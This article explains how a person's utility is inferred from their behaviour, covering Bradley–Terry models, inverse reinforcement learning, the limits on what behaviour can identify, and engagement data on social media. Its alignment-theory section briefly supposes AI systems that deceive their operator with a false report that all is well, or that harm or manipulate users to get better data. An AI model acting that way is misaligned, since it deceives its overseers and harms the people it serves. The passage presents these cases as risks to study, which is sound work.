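# Learning to predict a person's utility from behaviour without assuming its form

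## Predicting a person's utility from what they do

Utility prediction means using a record of a person's behaviour to estimate how much they value different outcomes. An outcome can be anything the person might care about, such as a film, a route to work, a chatbot's answer or a state of the world. Its utility is a number that is higher the more the person values it. Behaviour is anything an observer can record the person doing, including choices, purchases, clicks, movements and gestures. Economists have estimated utilities from choices since at least the 1970s. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, took up the same problem because nobody knows how to write down what people value in a form that a machine could pursue.

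The task has a simple form as a function. Let b stand for the record of a person's behaviour and o for an outcome. A predictor is a model f that takes both and returns a number:

f(b, o) ≈ u(o)

where u(o) is the person's actual utility for o. Put in one woman's purchase history and a bicycle, and f should return roughly what a bicycle is worth to her. With her neighbour's purchase history and the same bicycle, it should return a different number. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, set up the problem this way. Their predictor receives the situations an agent was in and the actions it took, never the rewards it got, and has to estimate what the agent was after.

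Most outcomes worth asking about do not appear in b. For example, someone who has never bought a bicycle still has a utility for one. People care about far more than they can ever show through their actions, so a predictor has to infer the rest from a small sample. De Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*.

A model that predicts a person's next action is often trained on the same data as one that predicts their utility, but it outputs an action rather than a value. The difference matters when circumstances change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. Because the rate has hardly varied, it is hard to predict the effect of a cut from past behaviour alone. Gillingham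 and colleagues instead estimated Danish car owners' preferences, then computed how people with those preferences would act under other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, increase revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

### Reward functions and behaviour models

Much of the research calls utility "reward". The word comes from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step t the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, and receives r(s, a), where r is the reward function. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

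r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

with γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In chess the reward function is easy to write: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Nobody has a comparable formula for wiping a table well.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers the reward function that would explain a set of recorded actions. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model had 360 million parameters, and the routes it recommended were 16 to 24% better on the project's measure of overall route quality. However, it describes travellers in general, and a predictor of one person's utility has to account for how that person differs from them.

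To infer rewards from actions, the method needs a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how people's rewards lead to their actions. The crudest model assumes that the person always takes the best action available. Another, Boltzmann rationality, makes better actions more likely but not certain. It sets the probability of an action proportional to e^(β × utility), where β measures how reliably the person acts on what they value. The same utilities can therefore produce quite different behaviour. If two options differ in utility by 1, the person picks the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 62% at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3.

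Plenty of behaviour fits neither model. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a film viewer who tries a range of genres before discovering that they like thrillers most. A recommender that assumes near-optimal choices will treat the early experiments as settled preferences. Other people plan badly, hold false beliefs about what their actions will do, or discount the future inconsistently. Some behaviour isn't an attempt to get the outcome. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) give the example of gestures, which people use to tell others about a goal. Pointing at a cup brings a person no closer to holding it, but shows an onlooker what they want.

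### The Bradley–Terry formula

For choices between two options, nearly everyone starts from the same behaviour model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to estimate the playing strengths of competitors, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, and it now carries their names. The probability that a person chooses A over B is the logistic function of the difference in utility:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

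The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when the difference is zero and approaches 100% as the difference grows in A's favour.

Suppose a person's utilities for three films A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. The difference between A and B is 1, so the person picks A over B with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73% of the time. The person also picks B over C about 73% of the time, because the difference is the same. The difference between A and C is 2, so the person picks A over C about 88% of the time. If all three are offered at once, the natural extension of the formula gives each film a share proportional to e raised to its utility: about 67% for A, 24% for B and 9% for C.

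One way to get these numbers is to suppose that each time the person chooses, a separate random amount is added to each option's utility, and the person takes the option with the highest total. If the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the logistic formula. For two options, it is also the same as Boltzmann rationality with β = 1.

The formula depends only on the differences between utilities, so utilities of 102, 101 and 100 would produce the same choices as 2, 1 and 0. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that choices can determine utilities at best up to an added constant. Researchers usually fix the constant by setting one option's utility to zero or making the utilities sum to zero. The formula also rules out some patterns of choice. No set of utilities fits a person who tends to pick A over B, B over C and C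 over A, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, presents the logistic choice model as a local approximation to a more complicated process. It does not imply that human values are single numbers or that choice follows a logistic curve, so the model should not be taken very seriously as psychology. The model is used because it is easy to fit.

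### What a black box removes

In older work, the researcher usually chose the form of the utility function before looking at the data. A route's utility might be −0.1 for every minute of travel plus −0.5 for every euro of toll, with only the two coefficients estimated from the data. If the person also dislikes left turns across traffic, that formula can't account for it. With a black box, the researcher instead feeds a description of the route into a neural network or some other flexible model, and training determines how the model computes a utility from the description.

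Learning the utility with a neural network doesn't require giving up the logistic curve. Fang and colleagues write the modern version as the logistic function of r(x) − r(y), where r is a neural network and x and y describe the two options. AI companies commonly train the reward models that score a chatbot's answers this way, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the method as a binary logit, a standard choice model in economics, with a learned function in place of the utility. So methods that don't assume the utility's form usually still assume how utility is linked to choice. Even if r can take any shape, an error in that assumed link will push it towards the wrong one. Some statisticians have tried relaxing this assumption, and Fang and colleagues describe a recent model of paired comparisons that leaves the link function unspecified.

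### Three ways to build a predictor

The most direct design fits a flexible utility function, represented by a neural network, to a person's recorded choices. The researcher assumes a behaviour model, normally Bradley–Terry, and adjusts the network to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate reward model to each user's comparisons between pairs of behaviour clips. In the notation above, b is the training data, and f(b, o) is the score that the trained network gives to o. This method doesn't require knowing anyone's true utility beforehand. However, each new person requires a new round of fitting, and one person may not supply many choices.

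Another design trains a single model on many agents whose utilities are already known. Schwarzer and colleagues collect examples of behaviour together with the reward function behind each one, and train a network to predict a state's reward from the behaviour and the state. Because the network takes the behaviour b as an input, it can predict a new person's rewards without retraining. The experimenter doesn't have to specify a model of behaviour either, since the network learns how reward relates to behaviour from the examples, including examples where the agent acts badly. But the method needs training agents whose utilities are known. In practice these are simulated users, artificial agents whose utility the experimenter sets, or people doing tasks with an assigned goal. The method also assumes that the behaviour it later receives is of the same kind as the behaviour in training.

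The third option is to use an existing model. A large language model is trained on an enormous amount of writing by and about people, so a researcher can give it one person's record and prompt it to predict what that person would want. *Large Behavior Model* (2026) applies this idea to shopping. It gives a language model a customer's past transactions, along with the current prices and choices, and the model simulates what the customer will do. The output is a decision, which must then be converted into a utility. If the simulated customer picks A over B in 73 runs out of 100, inverting the Bradley–Terry formula gives a utility difference of ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. That calculation reintroduces the behaviour model. Prompting the language model for a rating directly would avoid this, but the rating would need its own check.

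All of these designs rely on some link between utility and behaviour. The link can be found in an explicit equation when a model is fitted to choices, and in the code that makes the users act when they are simulated. A pretrained model learns it from training data, without anyone having written it down.

### The idea in alignment theory

Alignment researchers were discussing the problem well before current language models. The Alignment Forum's *Utility Extraction*, an encyclopedia entry last updated in 2020, lists three lines of work: estimating a person's utility from a database of other people's, refining an estimate by asking the most informative next question, and inferring utility from observed behaviour. A weakness of the last, according to the entry, is that it assumes people are consistent. The entry credits Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen with the first algorithms to allow for inconsistency,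 which treat odd choices as random departures from a true underlying utility. The Bradley–Terry model rests on the same idea. According to the LessWrong entry *Value learning*, Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 an agent that considers many candidate sets of values and weights each by how likely it is to be right.

Predictions of utility have to meet a higher standard in alignment than in commerce, where a retailer with a poor estimate loses a sale. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* describes the aim as inferring from human behaviour a utility function that is safe to maximise, meaning safe even if a powerful system pushes the world as far as possible towards whatever scores highest. Such a system would also have to do better than the people it learned from, and so to tell their mistakes from their values. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback,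 argued in an essay on this approach that this requires understanding how people are biased, which looks very hard even with infinite data.

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, argued for training systems to learn values instead of specifying the values by hand. Programmers cannot write a rule by hand for recognising a cat in a video, but they can train a system to do it. He suggested that values might be learned the same way, with people labelling outcomes as good or bad and a system generalising from the labels. His main worry was that the system would learn the wrong generalisation. He retold an old machine-learning parable about a classifier trained to find tanks hidden among trees. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without tanks on a sunny one, so the classifier learned to detect brightness. A system trained on happy people labelled good and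 suffering people labelled bad might likewise come to value anything human-shaped that says it is happy, including animatronic puppets.

Soares then considered a system that models its operator and extracts preferences from the model, and he counted inverse reinforcement learning as an attempt at this. He thought existing versions fell short because people care about more than what they observe. Suppose an operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The system could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the money this saves on the operator and report that all is well. An operator who trusts the report may prefer the second option, but would be horrified to learn the truth. As a long-run possibility, Soares suggested what he called a doubly indirect approach, in which a system would learn from labelled data how to extract preferences from the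 model.

In 2022 a LessWrong user writing as Aiyen proposed a similar approach, along with an environment to train in. The inspiration was go, which a neural network learned to play well even though nobody could state the rules of good play. Human values don't come with a score as go does, so Aiyen suggested training on artificial agents, which can be given one. The experimenter would put two agents in a virtual world such as DeepMind's XLand, give one of them (the user) an objective, and train the other (the predictor) to work out what that objective is. The predictions would be easy to check because the experimenter chose the objective. Aiyen hoped that, after enough practice on varied users, the predictor would have a general skill at learning values that could carry over to people. Several commenters doubted that it would.

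Aiyen feared that a capable system rewarded only for accurate prediction might do terrible things to get better data, such as dissecting brains. Aiyen therefore wanted the score to also depend on the predictor's actions, judged by the user's values at the start of the interaction. If u₀ is the user's utility function at the start and the predictor brings about outcome o, its actions score u₀(o). Suppose the user wants a cup of tea. A predictor that alters the user until an empty cup delights them gets no reward for that delight, because the original user wanted tea. Killing the user to prevent complaints fails for the same reason. The rule removes the reward for changing the user, but it does not guarantee what a trained system will try to do, as one critic in the discussion argued at length.

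Another reply brought up a smoker who wants to quit and can't. A predictor trained on simulated users who always do what they want will infer that the smoker wants both to smoke and to complain about it. To avoid this error, it would need training users with cravings they would rather not have, and the experimenter would have to decide which impulses count as the user's values. *AI safety research project ideas* proposes a similar experiment, which would simulate agents with both preferences and biases in a gridworld (a simple environment made of squares), train a classifier to recover the preferences, and test how many assumptions it needs. Jacob Cannell argued for a broader programme of testing AI systems inside simulations in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, also from 2022.

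One reader of Aiyen's post, new to the field, asked whether anyone had implemented the idea and offered to spend time building a minimal version. Schwarzer and colleagues have since done something very similar to the prediction half. They train a predictor on behaviour with known rewards, then let a simulated robot act on the predicted reward and score the result by the true one. The starting-values rule isn't needed there because the predictor itself takes no actions and has no user to manipulate.

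## What behaviour can and cannot show about utility

Two people with different utilities can behave in exactly the same way, in which case no amount of data on their behaviour can distinguish their utilities. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine its value, and utility is usually not identifiable from behaviour. Some differences in utility that behaviour doesn't reveal have no effect on how an assistant should act for the person, but others determine whether it should fetch something or hide it.

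### Gaps that do little harm

Choices don't determine the zero point of utility, as with the Bradley–Terry formula, and usually don't determine its scale either. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, give the example of a cook deciding how much butter to put in a risotto. She always picks the recipe she prefers, so her choices contain no errors. A flexible utility curve fitted to 30 of her comparisons, such as 6.5 units of butter over 3.5, produces the same preferences as her real curve but has a different shape. Any stretching or squeezing of the curve that keeps the recipes in the same order would fit her choices just as well.

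Knowing how a person ranks the options is enough to predict which one they will pick, but not which risks they will take. If a person prefers film A to B and B to C, their utilities for the three could be 10, 9 and 0, or 10, 1 and 0. Suppose they can either have B for certain or toss a fair coin for A or C. The toss is worth 5 on average, so they should take B in the first case and toss the coin in the second. Their choice would show which utilities are right. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that consistent preferences over gambles determine utility up to an added constant and a positive multiplier.

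A person's errors can also reveal the sizes of differences in utility. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that noisy comparisons can contain more information than perfect ones. Someone who never makes a mistake picks A over B every time, whether A is slightly better or vastly better. Someone who follows the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3. This only works if the errors follow the formula, and the observer has to see the same choice many times to estimate the percentages. Even then, the observer can't determine the unit of utility without knowing β, which multiplies the utility differences in the formula. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 with β = 1 produce the same choices as 4, 2 and 0 with β = 0.5. The unit doesn't matter for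 one person, since multiplying every utility by the same positive number never changes which option is best, but it does matter when adding up the utilities of several people.

Behaviour that unfolds over many steps leaves more open, because reward can move from one step to another without changing what the person should do. Ng and Russell recognised in 2000 that many reward functions explain the same optimal behaviour. The crudest is a reward of zero everywhere, under which every action is as good as any other. A less obvious case is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state, and add

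γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Let Φ be 5 for a café and 0 everywhere else. Walking into the café now earns a woman an extra 5γ. Walking out one step later costs her 5, which discounting reduces to 5γ, so the visit as a whole earns nothing extra. If she stays, she pays 5(1 − γ) on every step, and those payments also add up to 5γ in the end. A predictor could therefore output a reward function in which she loves entering cafés and hates leaving them, and nothing she did would contradict it. But acting on that function would do her no harm either, because it ranks her possible plans in the same order as her real rewards do.

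Skalse and colleagues worked out how much of a person's reward function can be determined from unlimited data of various kinds. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, their behaviour determines the reward except for potential shaping and one other change, which moves reward between an action's possible results while keeping the action's average the same. If the person always acts optimally, their behaviour determines much less, since it shows which action is best but not by how much. An observer who only wants to find the best plan in the same environment can still do so in either case.

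Reward functions that fit a person's behaviour equally well in one environment can disagree in another. Suppose a drinks machine gives tea or coffee with equal probability. Pressing the button is worth 1 on average if tea and coffee each have a reward of 1, but also if tea has a reward of 2 and coffee 0. If a machine in another building gives only coffee, pressing its button is worth 1 under the first reward function and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the odds of an action's results differ between two environments, a reward function that fits the first can give the action any average value in the second. The proof requires that reward depends on an action's result and not just on the action itself, as it normally would if people care about outcomes. This limitation matters because the reason for estimating utility was to predict behaviour when circumstances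 change, such as after a new tax on cars in Denmark. Observing the same person in several environments helps. Pressing the button on a machine that gives coffee 80% of the time and tea otherwise would be worth 1 under the first reward function and 0.4 under the second, so the person's use of it could show which is right.

### The gap that more data cannot close

All of these results assume the behaviour model is known. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) covers the case where the observer doesn't know how rational the person is, and so has to infer both the utility and the behaviour model from the same actions.

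Suppose somebody smokes on 90% of the occasions when they could, and not smoking has a utility of zero. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the utility of smoking is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. But β could also be −1, which would make the person more likely to do what they value less, and then the utility is about −2.2. Or the person might smoke out of a habit unrelated to what they value, in which case the utility could be any number.

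| Utility of smoking | How the person acts on it | Predicted rate of smoking | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2.2 | Usually does what they value more (β = 1) | 90% | Buying cigarettes |
| −2.2 | Usually does what they value less (β = −1) | 90% | Hiding the cigarettes |
| 0 | Follows a habit regardless of utility | 90% | Neither |

The three explanations give every future occasion the same probability, so a million more observations would not favour any of them.

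Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some behaviour model produces that behaviour from that reward function. Their one-line proof defines a model that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is, as the habit does in the smoker's case. They also construct a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and pair it with a model of somebody who always takes the highest immediate reward. Under that pair, the person never makes a mistake. Observing the person in more environments doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

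Machine learning often deals with ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, but the main result of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is that this fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. Any explanation of the smoker's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The habit explanation is that program plus a reward of zero, which makes it about as short as an explanation can be. The self-defeating explanation adds two minus signs to a sensible one, so the two are almost the same length.

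A sensible explanation also needs a judgement about which actions were mistakes, and the behaviour does not contain that judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include this bias, how strong it is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. These judgements add a lot of information, since people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and the same person can change their mind when someone argues with them.

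One weakness of the argument is that a program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages in which operations like flipping a sign are short. A language that favours the true explanation would be of little use in practice anyway, because one would have to know that explanation already to design it. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue only informally that the sensible explanation is longer, and they label that part a conjecture.

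People do infer what others want, and they often agree about it. The theorem applies to them too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. One might be that nobody always does the opposite of what they want. That would rule out β = −1 as a description of everything a person does, although many smokers describe their smoking in roughly that way.

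### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano made a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations, and using them to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He called this the easy version because it removes every difficulty of collecting and processing data, but he considered it far from solved.

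The table includes what the smoker would say if a friend asked whether they want to quit, because answering a question is behaviour. Even if they would say yes, an observer needs a reason to trust that answer over their smoking, and the table doesn't contain one.

Machine learning normally judges a model by how accurately it predicts. Christiano argued that this works if the goal is to do a task as well as an expert, but not if a system is supposed to do better than people, because a perfectly accurate model reproduces their mistakes. Any improvement over imitation has to come from a model of those mistakes, which the system can use to decide which parts of the behaviour to throw out. Christiano therefore called the error model "the main affair". But predictive accuracy can't be used to learn it, since mistakes are as much a part of the behaviour as good decisions. Writing it by hand didn't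 look promising to him either, because he thought describing how people depart from rationality would probably be as hard as writing a complete model of human behaviour.

He accepted that simple error models are good enough for narrow tasks where people act almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would be for designing a city or running a company. On this view, a predictor can be right about every choice a person makes and still get the sign of a utility wrong. The risk is greater in tasks where people err more often.

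### Evidence from outside the behaviour

Both arguments concern what behaviour shows on its own, so one reply is to add other evidence, such as a set of training agents whose utilities are already known. For instance, smokers who want to quit may buy nicotine patches or avoid certain friends. A network trained on many such smokers, labelled with their true utilities, can learn what such behaviour indicates about their utilities. Armstrong and Mindermann mention this kind of supervised learning as a promising direction. It doesn't refute their theorem, because whoever set the utilities put the normative assumption into the training data.

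The process that produces behaviour is another source of ambiguity about utility. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only four tens would beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win his money and have judged from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

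If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code to find out whether she is trying to win or lose. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above 50%. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below 50%. Reading the code only works if the variables represent what their names suggest, and a human brain doesn't have labelled variables. In practice, an observer would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would usually work with a human Alice, but point out that it relies on many normative assumptions about people.

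### What a wrong behaviour model costs

No behaviour model will be exactly right, so it matters how much error a wrong one causes. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested this on simulated people. When the observer knew the person's type of irrationality, that irrationality sometimes hindered the inference and sometimes helped. When the observer instead assumed Boltzmann rationality, its estimates worsened by much more than any of the irrationalities had changed them. In one example, a short-sighted person in a gridworld heads for a reward at the bottom because they can't see far enough to notice the one at the top. An observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the bottom reward is nearly as good as the top one, even if it is far worse.

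*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, a small error in the behaviour model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any dataset with continuous actions and any margin of error, however small, the paper constructs a person whose behaviour stays within that margin of the model but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. The example is contrived, because this person departs from the model only at the exact actions that happen to be in the dataset.

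Hong and colleagues then prove that the expected error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the behaviour model, if both the real behaviour and the model satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the condition requires that making an option more rewarding never makes the person less inclined to pick it. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding can't push them towards vanilla. They also found a simple navigation task that violates this condition, even though it seems safe to assume.

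Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging than the worst case. In three gridworlds, a simulated person could head past lava to a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer place worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated that risk, and others cared too little about later rewards. In both cases, the error in the goal's inferred value rose gradually with the error in the behaviour model. The researchers also collected play from 10 people in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were experts would infer the wrong position for the landing pad. As the researchers made the behaviour model more like the real players, the estimated position improved steadily. However, each task had only one unknown number to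 infer, which leaves far fewer ways to go wrong than inferring a utility function over everything a person cares about.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate reached more pessimistic conclusions in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which compared how much error different behaviour models tolerate. An observer who assumes that people always act optimally has no guarantee of a correct result if people depart from optimality in any way. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will still find the person's best course of action, as long as the action the person takes most often in each situation is the best one. This observer will rank all courses of action correctly only if the assumption is right in everything except the value of β. The smoker who wants to quit does not meet even the weaker condition, because the action they take most often is the worse one.

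A follow-up measured the size of the errors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount rate γ can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one. Potential shaping is the reason. Suppose the person's γ is 0.94 and the observer assumes 0.95. The observer then can't distinguish the true reward function from one with an extra

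0.95Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.94Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is harmless shaping for this person. The rest is a bonus for arriving in s′, which can be arbitrarily large because Φ can be any number. If Φ(s′) is 1,000, the person appears to get an extra 10 for going there. This could be a serious problem for estimating real utilities, because published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small mistakes about what actions lead to.

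These results concern what an algorithm can guarantee, and an algorithm biased toward small or simple reward functions may never select such an odd one. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible reward functions might avoid some of the failures, although the set must still contain the true one.

Skalse and Abate also criticise how Hong and colleagues measured error. The squared distance between two reward functions can be tiny even if they rank everything in opposite order, as with a reward function whose values are all very small and its negative. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. They list both points as limitations. The two sets of results are compatible, since Skalse and Abate's concern guarantees and Hong and colleagues' concern a handful of small tasks. But a black-box utility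 function, which can take almost any shape, is closer to the unrestricted case that Skalse and Abate studied than to a reward function whose only unknown is one coordinate of a landing pad. A better behaviour model will probably still improve the utility estimate, but nothing guarantees that a nearly right model gives a nearly right utility.

### People who are still learning what they like

Most of this work treats the person's behaviour as fixed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied someone who is still learning what they like, such as the film viewer in their example, and found that what an observer can infer depends on how that person learns.

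The person may be a no-regret learner. Regret is the total reward they have missed by not choosing the best option from the start. A no-regret learner may explore badly for a while, but their average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can predict that the best option for such a person is the one they chose last. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the total loss from following these predictions is at most 1 more than the bound on the person's regret.

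For any prediction method, there is a no-regret learner for whom the average error in the estimated sizes of the utilities never shrinks to zero, however long the observer watches. For example, once the film viewer has settled on thrillers, they pick thrillers every evening whether comedies are a close second or a distant one. These choices are enough for a recommender that only needs to choose tonight's film, but they don't show whether the viewer would pay extra for a thriller, or would mind much if only comedies were available.

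The observer can learn more if the viewer keeps making Boltzmann errors after the viewer has finished learning. If β = 1 and the viewer ends up watching thrillers 67% of the time, comedies 24% and documentaries 9%, then thrillers have a utility about 1 higher than comedies, and comedies about 1 higher than documentaries. The observer can estimate these shares from the whole record, because the early experiments matter less as it grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method's average error goes to zero if the person's beliefs about the rewards become accurate fast enough. The observer must know β, and the viewer must keep watching documentaries occasionally, because how often they do so shows how much worse documentaries are for them.

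### Clicks and viewing time

Online platforms have more behavioural data than any experiment, mostly clicks, likes and time spent. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that even a platform that only wanted to make its users happy could misread this data. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps. The guest may have loved them and want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could refill it without hesitation.

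In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and responds only to the current item, while system 2 thinks ahead and cares about the value of the whole session. They treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. While the user still wants more, each item gives system 2 an average utility of v. After each item, the user still wants more with probability q. Time spent on an item could have gone to something else worth W. With probability p, an item also appeals to system 1, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave.

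On average, the user wants 1/(1 − q) items. After that, impulse keeps them on the platform for another p/(1 − p) items that bring no utility and still use up time. If the user's impulses are unrelated to how valuable the items are, this gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The table works this out for v = 2 and W = 1.

| q | p | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net utility |
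|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | +4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | +1 |
| 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 9 | +7 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

A platform that sees sessions grow from 6 items to 9 can't tell whether its content has become more satisfying or just more compulsive. More satisfying content would raise the user's utility from 4 to 7, while more compulsive content would cut it to 1. If the content became even more compulsive, a visit would last 14 items and leave the user worse off than staying away. The user, deciding with System 2, foresees this and doesn't open the app. The platform sees engagement rise steadily until the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

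The model shows that long sessions can go with low utility, but finding out how often they do requires asking users. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023, when Twitter ranked tweets by predicting how users would engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each participant, without letting them see the page. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

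Including the chronological tweets mattered because people choose whom to follow, and the algorithm might show somebody a lot of angry tweets just because they follow angry people. The survey question addressed the further possibility that people prefer the angrier tweets from the accounts they follow and have no other way to select them.

The algorithm's tweets were more emotional and more hostile to the other political side than the chronological ones. Participants said they felt more anger, sadness and anxiety after reading them, but also more happiness, and the political ones left them with a worse opinion of the other side. When asked, participants did not prefer the algorithm's political tweets. Yet Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological order, so time spent alone would suggest that users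 wanted the algorithm's timeline.

Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the tweets that participants said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's timeline, but possibly more content that agreed with the participants' existing views. Participants never used this timeline, so the study can't show whether they would have been happier with it.

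### Which behaviour is better evidence

An action is good evidence of utility when few other explanations would produce it. Lingering on a post is weak evidence, because people linger on posts that please, enrage or confuse them. Following an account or pressing a button to see less of something takes a decision, so impulse is a less likely explanation. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, opening the app is better evidence than staying on it, since only system 2 decides whether to visit. Real people also open apps out of habit, so the difference is probably less sharp than in the model.

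What the person could have chosen instead also matters. Someone who picks the best of three films on a screen has not rejected the thousands that weren't shown. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that a wrong assumption about the available options can be catastrophic for the inference. A record that includes the alternatives is therefore more useful than a list of what the person watched. Direct comparisons always include the alternative, and the researcher can choose the pairs. According to Skalse and colleagues' analysis, noisy comparisons between short stretches of behaviour leave less ambiguity about the reward function than even unlimited demonstrations do, although this again assumes that the noise has the Boltzmann form.

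Asking people what they want reduces the influence of impulse, but it has other problems. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over answers, because people may not do what they say, and they may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Even the order of the questions can change the answers. Survey answers are also scarcer than clicks. Platforms already combine the two to some extent. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms train models to predict survey answers and use those predictions in ranking, and that doing so can make users more likely to stay. Clicks and viewing time are still the main input to these systems, but the platform can check them against the survey answers.

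## Fitting a flexible utility function to recorded choices

To fit a utility function to a person's comparisons, a researcher describes each option by a few numbers, called features, such as a route's travel time and toll. A flexible function u converts the features into a utility, and the researcher adjusts u until the person's choices are as probable as possible under a behaviour model such as Bradley–Terry.

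Suppose a commuter took route A over B on one day, B over A on another, and B over C on a third. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, Bradley–Terry gives those choices probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.73. Their product, the likelihood, is 0.14. With utilities of 1, 1 and 0, the likelihood is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.73, or 0.18, so these utilities fit better. With thousands of choices, a computer fits u by changing it in small steps that raise the likelihood.

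Maximising likelihood alone can give absurd answers when there is little data. The commuter never chose C, so lowering C's utility from 0 to −10 raises the probability of the third choice from 73% to 99.998%, and lowering it further always raises it slightly more. The best fit for C is therefore minus infinity, based on a single morning's choice. Gaussian processes prevent this with a prior, which specifies in advance how plausible different utility functions are. Neural networks usually prevent it with a penalty on large weights.

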